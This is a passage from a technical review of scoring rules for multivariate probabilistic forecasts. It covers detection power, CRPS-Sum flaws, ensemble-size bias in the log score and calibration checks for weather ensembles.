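Suppose a Gaussian forecast has one mean wrong by $\delta$ standard deviations and everything else right. The difference in log scores then has a mean of $\delta^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $\delta$. With 30 occasions, the power reaches 0.8 when $\delta$ is 0.91.

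### Nineteen errors of matched size

Marcotte and colleagues set the size of every error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time with 30 observations. They chose 30 as a realistic number of windows for a rolling evaluation. Eleven of the errors concern the distributions of individual quantities, such as a wrong mean in one or all quantities. Six concern correlations, and two concern the number of clusters in the data.

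Many of these errors shrink as the number of quantities grows, because the log score adds up small pieces of evidence. When all the means are wrong, each is off by 0.23 standard deviations with 16 quantities but by only 0.014 with 4,096. When the forecast misses a correlation between every pair, that correlation falls from 0.21 to 0.0012. Even a correlation of 0.0012 makes the variance of the total of 4,096 quantities nearly six times what a forecast that assumes independence implies.

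Marcotte and colleagues computed the log score from the exact forecast density and the other scores (average CRPS, energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani) from random samples of the true and wrong distributions. They varied the number of samples.

### Detection rates by type of error

The table gives the highest power that each score reached at any sample size, averaged over the different numbers of quantities. A range covers errors in both directions.

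| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean wrong | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| All means wrong | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| One standard deviation wrong | 0.40–0.67 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
| All standard deviations wrong | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Positive correlations missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
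| Correlations within separate pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Skewness missing | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two clusters forecast as one | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| One cluster forecast as two | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Values below about 0.1 mean very little. The average CRPS cannot detect wrong correlations, yet its value is 0.08 instead of the expected 0.05, probably because each value is based on the highest of several noisy estimates.

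The CRPS and energy score detect errors in the mean well, but only when there are far more samples than quantities. They matched the log score with up to 32 quantities and at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than quantities, their power fell below 0.2, and matching the log score would have taken about 300 observations.

Sampling noise explains this drop. If only one mean is wrong, every other quantity should have the same CRPS under both forecasts, but each forecast's CRPS is estimated from different random samples, and the small differences add up. For $d$ independent Gaussian quantities and $m$ samples, the noise in the summed CRPS difference has a variance of about $0.8\,d/m$, while the quantity with the wrong mean contributes a variance of 0.24. With exact forecast distributions, the CRPS would detect the error 80% of the time, as often as the log score does, so the log score's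 advantage for this error comes entirely from having the exact density. With samples, the CRPS still detects the error 77% of the time when $m = 32d$, but only 16% of the time when $m = d/4$.

As expected, the variogram score misses an equal shift in all the means. It detects most errors in spread better than the CRPS and energy score do, so Marcotte and colleagues describe it as complementary to those two scores.

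Only the Dawid–Sebastiani score comes close to the log score at detecting missing correlations, and it reached a power of 0.8 only with 32 quantities and 16,384 samples. It has an advantage here because the data are Gaussian, so with the exact mean and covariance it would rank these forecasts just as the log score does. Its shortfall therefore comes from estimating the covariance matrix. The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of observations to match the log score.

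In a separate test with 16 quantities and 4,096 samples, every score except the CRPS reached perfect power as the missing correlation increased. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores were clearly more reliable than the energy score for correlations up to 0.4.

All the alternative scores largely failed to detect skewness and extra clusters. When a forecast merges two clusters into one, the centres of those clusters are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, and a histogram of the total would show two clear peaks. But each quantity on its own looks almost Gaussian, and the forecast has the correct mean and covariance matrix.

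### Solar power with a known truth

Marcotte and colleagues then ran a more realistic test. They fitted TACTiS, a neural forecasting model with a computable density, to the output of 137 solar plants and treated its forecast as the truth. The forecast covers 12 hours in ten-minute steps for each plant, or 9,864 quantities in total. They used 100 samples.

They also measured what each error would cost a manager who chooses up to 50 plants to run and promises an amount of electricity $s_t$ for each period. The manager maximises

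$$E\left[\sum_t \left(s_t - 10\max\Bigl(0,\ s_t - \sum_i a_i p_{it}\Bigr)\right)\right],$$

where $p_{it}$ is the output of plant $i$ and $a_i$ is 1 if the plant runs and 0 otherwise. Each missing unit of electricity costs ten times what a promised unit earns. A forecast that ignores correlations can lead the manager to choose plants that all lie under the same clouds.

| Error in the forecast | Profit lost | Log score | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
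|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 2.3% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The energy and variogram scores usually fail to detect the most damaging error, and the CRPS does not detect the broken correlations. Using the CRPS with either the energy score or the variogram score would detect all three errors most of the time.

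Perfect detection of broken correlations is surprising with so few samples, but Marcotte and colleagues suggest the task may have been easy. The correlations between neighbouring plants and successive ten-minute periods are probably far stronger than those in the benchmark. The experiment also reused the same 100 samples throughout, which leaves out some sampling noise and makes the alternatives look better than they are.

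The energy and variogram scores detected broken correlations less reliably on two other datasets. In the paper's appendix, both have a power of at least 0.99 on solar data. On air pollution data, the power is 0.34 for the energy score and 0.30 for the variogram score, and on electricity data it is 0.35 and 0.71. The appendix also gives lower solar figures for values multiplied by 1.05, with a power of 0.37 for the CRPS and 0.30 for the energy and variogram scores. These lower solar figures match what the power formula predicts for 7 windows instead of 30.

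### Why the log score does so well against the truth

The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains much of the log score's success. It applies when choosing between two fully specified densities, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate under $f_0$, the most powerful one under $f_1$ rejects $f_0$ when the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$ of the data exceeds a threshold $k$.

The proof is short. Let $C$ be the set of outcomes for which this test rejects $f_0$, and $D$ the corresponding set for another test with the same false-alarm rate. The parts of $C$ and $D$ that do not overlap must have equal probability under $f_0$. In the part of $C$ outside $D$, $f_1$ is more than $k$ times $f_0$, while in the part of $D$ outside $C$ it is at most $k$ times $f_0$. Therefore

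$$P_1(C \setminus D) \ \ge\ k\,P_0(C \setminus D) \ =\ k\,P_0(D \setminus C) \ \ge\ P_1(D \setminus C),$$

and $C$ has at least as much power as $D$.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores. A Diebold–Mariano test with the log score therefore resembles the best possible test, although it estimates its threshold from the data. Lerch and colleagues add that small errors in either density, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reduce power only slightly.

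Other scores still beat the log score in a few of the benchmark's cases. For example, the variogram score was better at detecting one wrong standard deviation when there were fewer than 128 quantities and more than 8,192 samples. This does not contradict the lemma, which applies only if a test has exactly the intended false-alarm rate, as *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out. The benchmark's normal approximation does not guarantee that rate. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, some tests also exceeded the lemma's limit on power, but they raised false alarms too often.

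The best score also depends on which outcomes matter to the evaluator. In *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, Holzmann and Klar (2016) consider an evaluator interested only in one region, such as large financial losses. The competing hypotheses then specify the density inside that region but not its shape elsewhere. Holzmann and Klar prove that the optimal test uses the censored likelihood score instead of the ordinary log score.

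### Two wrong forecasts

The benchmark always compares a wrong forecast with the truth. Under any proper score, the truth's expected score is at least as good as the wrong forecast's, so the main question is how much data each score needs to detect the error. The usual complaint about the log score is about how it ranks two wrong forecasts. Different scores can rank these differently even with unlimited data, and power then measures only how quickly each score's own ranking becomes clear. In the ten-town example, more data would make an evaluator more certain that the forecast with no correlations has the better expected log score, but that forecast would still be the wrong choice for the energy company.

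Both findings have the same cause. The log scores of two forecasts differ greatly when one forecast gives the outcome a much lower density than the other does. If one of the forecasts is true, such an outcome is good evidence against the other, but if both are wrong, it may reveal an error that hardly matters to the user. Waghmare and Ziegel consider this disagreement between scores unavoidable and conclude that evaluators must choose a score that suits the application.

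The log score can also do worse than the CRPS when all proper scores rank the forecasts in the same order, as it did in the heavy-tailed simulation by Lerch and colleagues. That simulation compared two wrong forecasts, a Gaussian and a better one that mixed the Gaussian equally with the true distribution. Nau proved in 1985 that such a mixture does at least as well as the Gaussian under every proper score.

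The benchmark's design favours the log score in two further ways. First, each error is made large enough for the log score to detect, so the log score cannot fail. Second, none of the 19 errors involves heavy tails, which make log-score differences especially variable. In the ten-town example, the Gaussian forecast scores worse than the true t distribution by an expected 0.62 a day, with a standard deviation of 3.4. By the power formula, the log score would detect this error only about 26% of the time with 30 observations.

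The exact density is also often unavailable. In *Scoring rule nets*, Roordink and Hess (2024) left the log score out of their comparison of regression models because several models produced no density. They found that the score depended considerably on how they estimated the density.

### Windows and samples in published evaluations

Marcotte and colleagues reviewed the datasets that machine-learning researchers usually use to compare multivariate forecasting models. Most studies drew between 100 and 1,000 samples from each forecast.

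| Dataset | Quantities in each forecast | Evaluation windows |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 240 | 5 |
| Solar power | 3,288 | 7 |
| Electricity | 8,880 | 7 |
| Road traffic | 23,112 | 7 |
| Taxi trips | 29,136 | 57 |
| Wikipedia | 60,000 | 5 |

With so few windows, even the log score would often miss the benchmark's errors. Its power to detect them would fall from 0.80 with 30 windows to 0.33 with seven and 0.26 with five.

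Marcotte and colleagues recommend many more windows and many more samples. More windows always increase power, and the electricity dataset, with 5,790 time points, could easily provide more than seven windows. More samples help only up to a limit, but they require no new data. The researchers also advise checking the benchmark for the errors that matter most in the application, and using calibration checks and correlation plots alongside the scores. A long test period also helps because, as Ziel and Berk note, the Diebold–Mariano test is accurate only with many observations.

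Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow this advice unevenly. *TimePre* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the established protocol and six standard datasets. *CLaST* (2026) tests on the last 20% of each series, or about seven months of its three years of hourly electricity data. That allows far more test windows than a week would, although overlapping windows contain less independent information.

Progress on measuring dependence has been slower. *CLaST* reports the CRPS and a normalised absolute error. *StaTS* (2026) uses the CRPS with absolute and squared errors, and averages errors over variables and time steps. *TimeES* (2026) adds QICE, which checks how often outcomes fall between the forecast's quantiles. The electricity forecasts in *TimeES* cover 321 customers over 192 hours, which makes more than 61,000 quantities, but none of its four measures tests whether the forecasts capture the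 dependence between them.

According to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), some standard benchmarks, including the Monash archive, LTSF and BasicTS, do not evaluate probabilities, while ProbTS, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench evaluate forecast distributions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to following the recommendations in *FaCoDiff*. They report energy and variogram scores as well as scores for single variables, and their model has the best variogram score on eight of nine datasets. They also shuffled the model's samples to remove the dependence between variables while keeping each variable's own forecasts the same. This made the joint scores worse on both datasets they tested, so the scores were sensitive enough to detect the dependence the model had learned.

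Marcotte and colleagues also call for new scores that work better with limited data. *Scoring rule nets* proposes one called the conditional CRPS. For two towns, it adds the CRPS of the first town's forecast to the CRPS of the second town's forecast given the first town's observed temperature. If both standard deviations are equal and the true correlation is 0.8, ignoring the correlation raises the expected conditional CRPS by 25% and the expected energy score by 2.9%. But the forecaster must supply conditional distributions, which are hard to obtain from a few hundred samples.

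### CRPS-Sum

Many machine-learning papers use CRPS-Sum, which David Salinas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The evaluator adds up all the variables at each time step, in every forecast sample and in the observed data, and computes the CRPS of the total. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because different joint forecasts can imply the same distribution for the total.

*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) compares GP-Copula, an advanced model from the Salinas paper, with two trivial forecasts on daily exchange rates for eight currencies. The first trivial forecast predicts the same number for every currency, the average of the eight currencies' latest rates. The second predicts that each currency will stay at its latest rate. Both add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 for the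 first and 0.01 for the second.

| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same value for all currencies | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Latest value of each currency | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial forecast predicts individual currencies badly, with a CRPS 48 times that of GP-Copula. But it beats GP-Copula on CRPS-Sum, because its eight copies of the average add up to the latest total and the individual errors cancel.

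The second trivial forecast beats GP-Copula on all three measures. The latest value is notoriously hard to beat as a forecast of exchange rates, so this result may reflect a weakness in GP-Copula more than a flaw in the scores. In plots of the samples for one currency, the trivial forecast looked like random noise, but Koochali and colleagues could hardly see a meaningful pattern in GP-Copula's samples either.

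CRPS-Sum also penalizes wrong correlations unevenly. Suppose two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast treats them as independent, which implies a standard deviation of 1.41 for their total. If the true correlation is 0.8, the total's standard deviation is actually 1.90, and the error raises the expected CRPS-Sum by 1.8%. If the true correlation is −0.8, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the increase is 23%. Koochali and colleagues observed the same asymmetry in simulations. With a correlation of −1, the total is constant and contains no information about how the individual quantities vary.

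Marcotte and colleagues did not test CRPS-Sum, but the power formula shows how it would perform on two of their errors. If a forecast of 4,096 quantities omits a small positive correlation between every pair, its forecast for the total is far too narrow. CRPS-Sum would detect this about 77% of the time with 30 windows, almost as often as the log score. If the missing correlations instead alternate between positive and negative, they nearly cancel in the total, and CRPS-Sum would almost never detect the error.

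CRPS-Sum is therefore a reasonable choice when the total is what matters, as for the energy company, but it is a poor general measure of a joint forecast. Koochali and colleagues recommend checking the CRPS of the individual variables first, and criticise papers that omit these scores or base their conclusions on CRPS-Sum alone.

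## Weather ensembles: scoring forecasts that have no density

Weather services express uncertainty by running a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs form an ensemble, and each run is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 members for medium-range forecasts and 100 for extended-range ones.

An ensemble is a set of simulated outcomes, so it has no density. To compute a log score, an analyst must assume a distribution or estimate one from the members, and the score then depends on that choice as well as on the ensemble.

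### Estimating a density from the members

One way to estimate a density is to centre a small Gaussian bump on every member and average the bumps. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023) warn in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* that this is hard even for one quantity and unreliable for more than a few.

Suppose 50 members come from the true distribution of ten uncorrelated Gaussian quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a typical outcome, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10, the true log score is 14.2. The nearest member is usually about 2.6 standard deviations away, so the estimated score depends almost entirely on the width of the bumps. It is about 15 with a width of 1, about 20 with a width of 0.5, and over 50 with a width of 0.25.

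### The Gaussian route

The usual alternative is to fit a Gaussian with the ensemble's mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. For $d$ quantities, its log score is

$$\mathrm{LogS} = \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\left[\log\det S + (y-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(y-m)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Dawid–Sebastiani score. For an ensemble, this score therefore equals the log score of a Gaussian forecast, up to a constant and a factor of two, even though the forecaster did not issue one.

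In the ten-town example, a very large ensemble from the true t distribution would therefore get the same score every day as one from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so a weather service that corrected the tails of its forecasts would see no improvement in its score.

Extreme outcomes still weigh heavily because the score contains the squared Mahalanobis distance $q$. Under the t distribution, the 2% of days with $q$ above 40 account for 13% of the average $q$. A forecast whose variances are all 10% too small scores 0.06 worse than one with the right covariance on a day with $q = 10$, and 8.9 worse on a day with $q = 90$, which is more than 150 times as large a penalty.

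The score cannot be computed unless the ensemble has more members than there are forecast quantities. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) evaluates 50-member wind forecasts at 129 German stations. Fifty members can vary in at most 49 independent directions, so the ensemble has no spread in at least 80 others. Its covariance matrix therefore has a determinant of zero and no inverse.

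Lakatos avoids this problem by using the graphical lasso, which estimates the inverse covariance matrix while shrinking its smaller entries to zero. Lakatos uses the same adjustment strength for every forecast and method, so no method benefits from its own tuning. But the adjusted matrix is no longer the ensemble's covariance, so the score again depends on an assumption as well as the forecast.

### How the score depends on ensemble size

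Even when the covariance matrix has an inverse, a small ensemble gets a worse score than a large one from the same distribution. With few members, the estimated spread is by chance far too small in some directions, and outcomes that differ from the mean in those directions look extreme. For $M$ members from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the average inverse is

$$E[S^{-1}] = \frac{M-1}{M-d-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad M > d+2.$$

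With 16 members and 12 quantities, the factor is 7.5.

*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) derives the resulting penalty for a perfect ensemble, one whose members come from the same Gaussian as the outcome. For a large ensemble of $M$ members forecasting $d$ quantities, the penalty is approximately $d(d+3)/(4M)$, whatever the covariance. When $d$ is large, doubling it requires almost four times as many members to keep the penalty the same. The table gives values from the exact formula.

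| Members | Penalty, 2 quantities | Penalty, 10 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 5.65 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

With 50 members and ten quantities, the penalty is larger than the 0.62 that the Gaussian forecast lost in the ten-town example by having the wrong tails.

Leutbecher and Baran's fair log score removes this penalty on average:

$$\mathrm{LogS}^{F} = \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\log\det S + \tfrac{M-d-2}{2(M-1)}\,(y-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac12\left[\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi\!\left(\tfrac{M-i}{2}\right) - d\log\tfrac{M-1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{M}\right].$$

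The fraction in front of the squared distance cancels the inflation of the inverse, and the last bracket corrects the remaining bias. As before, $\psi$ is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$.

The correction was tested on subsets of 8 to 100 members from ECMWF's 100-member forecasts, using 91 days in autumn 2023. Each of the 13 test cases covered 2 to 12 quantities, such as temperature at several points 1,000 km apart or wind at several heights. Without the correction, ensemble size could affect the score more than an extra week of lead time. For wind at six heights, a 15-day forecast with 100 members scored better than a two-day forecast with 24.

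| Forecast | Score gap between 16 and 100 members, day 2 | Gap after correction, day 2 | Gap before correction, day 5 | Gap after correction, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at one height (2 quantities, 850 hPa) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Temperature at 9 points | 16.15 | 0.03 | 11.23 | 0.28 |
| Wind at 6 heights (12 quantities) | 68.83 | 0.20 | 55.09 | 0.66 |

For a perfect Gaussian ensemble, the gap in the last row would be about 37. The larger gap at day 2 suggests that the real ensemble was too narrow, because the inflated inverse multiplies the outcome's distance from the mean.

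The correction assumes Gaussian members, and real forecasts depart from that assumption more as the lead time grows. In several test cases, a normality test gave values as large as those for a uniform distribution. The correction was less accurate for those forecasts but still removed at least 88% of the gap at day 5. The fair score estimates the score of a Gaussian fitted to an infinitely large ensemble, so it still does not account for the shape of the tails.

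Giving every competing ensemble the same number of members doesn't solve the problem either. Leutbecher and Baran simulated two quantities with a true correlation of 0.9. With 6 or 12 members, ensembles from distributions with weaker correlations got better uncorrected scores. Their formulas give the best uncorrected score at a correlation of about 0.79 with 6 members and 0.87 with 12. A developer who used this score to choose designs on small ensembles would therefore make the full-size forecasts worse. The fair score was best at 0.9 even with 6 members.

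Ensemble size affects the energy score much less. The usual estimate of the score averages the distance over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, which makes the spread look too small. For a perfect ensemble of $M$ members, this raises the expected score by a fraction $1/M$, or 2% with 50 members, regardless of how many quantities are forecast. This matters because differences between good forecasting methods are often no larger. The fair version leaves out the self-pairs. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) gives both versions, and *STIPP* (2026), which corrects forecasts for the French Alps, uses the fair one.

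### Replacing learned correlations

Changing only the dependence between a forecast's variables and scoring the forecast again shows how much each score responds to dependence. Yi and Seo did this with their five-variable Gaussian forecasts for South Korean weather stations. They kept every mean and variance but replaced the correlations their neural network had learned.

Replacing the learned correlations with zeros worsened the joint log score by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, depending on the lead time, so the learned correlations gave the outcomes roughly 10 to 100 times as much density per station. A fixed correlation matrix estimated from the training data scored worse than the learned ones by 0.38 to 1.46. The energy score differed by less than 1% between learned and zero correlations. Yi and Seo also calculated the variogram score, but they measure the value of dependence mainly with the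 log score and scores for derived quantities.

Most of the large log-score loss probably comes from one nearly collinear pair, station pressure and sea-level pressure, so it does not show that correlations matter greatly for every use. Setting the correlation between the two pressures to zero made the forecast standard deviation of their difference 9 times larger at one hour and 32 times larger at 48 hours. If the two pressures are about equally uncertain, errors of that size alone worsen the log score by about 1.9 at one hour and 3.1 at 48 hours.

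Yi and Seo also scored the probability of a rare combination of heat and dry air. Replacing the learned correlations changed that score only slightly, and improved it by 1.4 to 4.2% for forecasts 6 to 48 hours ahead. The log score is a reliable guide to which correlations to use for forecasting the pressure difference, but not for warning of hot, dry weather.

### Shuffling ensembles across stations

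An analyst can remove the dependence between variables in an ensemble that has no density by shuffling its values. Howard and Barnes (2026) did this with sea-level forecasts at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* They trained a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, and drew 500 members for each of 184 dates from 2022 to 2025. They then shuffled the values at each gauge independently among the members. This removed the correlations between gauges without changing the forecast distribution at any single gauge.

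Shuffling the model's forecast hardly changed the energy score. The effect was statistically significant but only slightly larger than that of shuffling a reference forecast made of random past sea levels for the same time of year. The variogram score became much worse after shuffling, so the dependence in the model's forecast clearly carried some information.

That information was still not good enough to beat the reference. The model had a better CRPS than the reference at all four lead times, from 2 to 12 weeks. Its energy score was better at the shorter lead times and not significantly different at 8 and 12 weeks, but its variogram score was worse at all four. The variogram score fell furthest behind the reference for the pair of Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes suspect that the model overstates this correlation.

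A small bias at one gauge, like a wrong correlation, can worsen the variogram score. If two gauges have a correlation of 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation only a fifth as large as that of either gauge. Shifting one gauge's forecast by a fifth of its standard deviation would barely affect its CRPS, but would shift the forecast difference by a full standard deviation of that difference.

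Howard and Barnes found a similar gap in Lorenz-96, a simplified set of equations for the atmosphere that lets researchers generate unlimited data. At 5 and 10 days, the diffusion model's CRPS improved on the reference by more than its variogram score did, even when the model was trained on the equivalent of 170 years of data. For 5-day forecasts, the ratio of the percentage improvement in the variogram score to that in the CRPS was 0.75 for the diffusion model and 0.91 for an ensemble that ran the true equations with a similar spread. A perfect forecast would not necessarily have a ratio of 1, since the two percentages measure different things, so comparing the two ensembles is more informative than either ratio alone.

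The energy score's weak sensitivity to dependence also matters when it is used to train models. *MUNDO* (Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to fill in missing time steps in physical simulations. In some systems, training on the energy score alone produced too much fine-scale variation, so the paper adds a penalty based on the variogram score or on the distribution of spatial scales.

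### What calibration checks add

Scores rank forecasts against one another, but even the best-scoring forecast may have an obvious fault. A calibration check compares a forecast with the outcomes directly. Knüppel and colleagues use a demanding definition, under which a forecast is calibrated if no correction based on the forecast alone could improve it.

The method reduces each joint forecast and its outcome to one number. The analyst draws many outcomes from the forecast, scores each as if it had happened, and records the share that score at least as well as the real outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram over many days is flat. Too many values near 1 mean that the real outcomes score worse than the forecasts implied, a sign of overconfidence. If the true variance of two Gaussian quantities is twice the forecast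 variance, 32% of the values fall above 0.9. The method can use the log score when the forecast has a density and the energy score when there are only samples.

This check can find errors that the Dawid–Sebastiani score misses. In the ten-town example, the Gaussian forecast has the right mean and covariance but the wrong tails. If the check uses the log score, 31% of the values would fall in the lowest tenth and 15% in the highest, because the real data have more quiet days and more extreme days than a Gaussian would produce.

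Knüppel and colleagues also propose a simpler test that compares the average score with the average that the forecast implies. With the log score, this test would miss the wrong tails, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 10 under both distributions. It would also miss a Gaussian forecast that has the right means and variances but omits all the correlations. Yi and Seo compare the average squared Mahalanobis distance with its ideal value of 5, which misses the same kinds of errors. Their check does detect errors in the overall spread. Before they rescaled the covariance, the average rose from 4.2 one hour ahead to 6.3 at 12 hours, so the forecasts went from too wide to too narrow.

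Weather researchers more often use multivariate rank histograms. To build one, they pool the outcome with the ensemble members, reduce each to a single number and record where the outcome ranks. One version averages the ranks over all stations, and another measures how central each point is among the others. Lakatos uses both, along with versions based on the energy score and on dependence.

In *Evaluating multivariate ensemble forecasts*, Leutbecher, Baran and Ben Bouallègue propose a histogram for two quantities that records the outcome's rank among the ensemble members for each. Dependent quantities tend to have related ranks, so a good ensemble does not produce a flat histogram. They therefore build a reference histogram by treating the members as if they were outcomes. If the two histograms differ by more than sampling noise, the ensemble's dependence or its individual distributions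 are wrong, and separate histograms for each quantity help to tell which.

A forecast can have a flat histogram without being informative. For example, a forecast that gives long-run frequencies for the time of year can be perfectly calibrated but has no information specific to tomorrow. Calibration checks therefore cannot replace proper scores for ranking forecasts.

### Reading the results together

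Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, found that scores and calibration disagreed sharply. They corrected ECMWF forecasts of the east–west and north–south wind at 60 German stations and tested seven models on 944 days. The reliability index in the table sums how far the bars of an energy-score histogram deviate from a flat histogram, so lower is better.

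| Model | Energy score | Variogram score | Log score | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, wind components independent | 1.186 | 0.421 | 3.384 | 0.059 |
| Gaussian from a neural network | 1.081 | 0.365 | 3.193 | 0.136 |
| Flexible copula model | 1.114 | 0.382 | 3.274 | 0.019 |

The neural network has the best scores of all seven models but the worst calibration. It is still the best choice for general use because its forecasts are more informative. Its histogram has too many values in the last bin, which shows that a further correction could improve the forecasts. This excess matters to anyone who needs the probability of unusual winds. Gaussian tails may be part of the cause, but they can't be all of it, because simpler Gaussian models have much lower reliability indices.

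The log scores in the last row leave out three test days on which the copula models scored infinity, because including them would have made those models' averages infinite. As with trimming crisis quarters, dropping days because of their scores removes the evidence that a model assigned zero density to an outcome that occurred. The network ranks first with or without those days, but readers should know about them before using the copula model for risk.

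Weather services often correct each station's forecast separately, which can destroy the dependence between stations. In Lakatos's study, this correction improved the CRPS by 13% and the energy score by 4% for wind, but made the variogram score significantly worse. The pattern was the same for temperature. When the energy score improves but the variogram score worsens, a likely explanation is that better forecasts for individual stations have outweighed a loss of dependence.

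To restore the dependence, forecasters rearrange the corrected values so that their ranks follow a template. One method takes the template from past days that match the current forecast. Lakatos instead searches for a template that minimises the energy and variogram scores on training data, and one version of this search also penalises uneven rank histograms. The table shows results for spatial dependence at 24 stations, with percentage improvements over the template from past days.

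| Template | Energy score improvement | Variogram score improvement | Regularised Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching past days | Reference | Reference | 73.8 |
| Optimised, updated daily | 4.0% | 3.7% | 62.4 |
| Optimised with histogram penalties, updated daily | 2.6% | 0.3% | 15.1 |
| Optimised on uncorrected ensembles, updated daily | 2.8% | −2.2% | 80.6 |
| None | −7.8% | −9.5% | 1,830.6 |

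Having no template is worst on all three scores, so a reader can be confident in that result. The ranking of the optimised templates depends on the score. The version with histogram penalties loses most of the variogram-score gain but has a much better Dawid–Sebastiani score. That score is very sensitive to combinations of stations whose forecast spread is too small, so a user who needs differences or other combinations across stations has reason to prefer this version. The template optimised on uncorrected ensembles is significantly better on the energy score but significantly worse on the other two, so its energy-score gain is weak evidence of better dependence.

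The optimised templates also have an advantage on the energy and variogram scores, because Lakatos chose them to minimise those scores. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is a more independent check. In the separate temperature study, every optimised version significantly beat the reference on the energy and variogram scores, but none did on the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

In Lakatos's wind and temperature studies, different methods perform best on different versions of the rank histogram. Some of these differences may be noise, because with 51 possible ranks and about 270 days, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have a reliability index of about 0.34 by chance.
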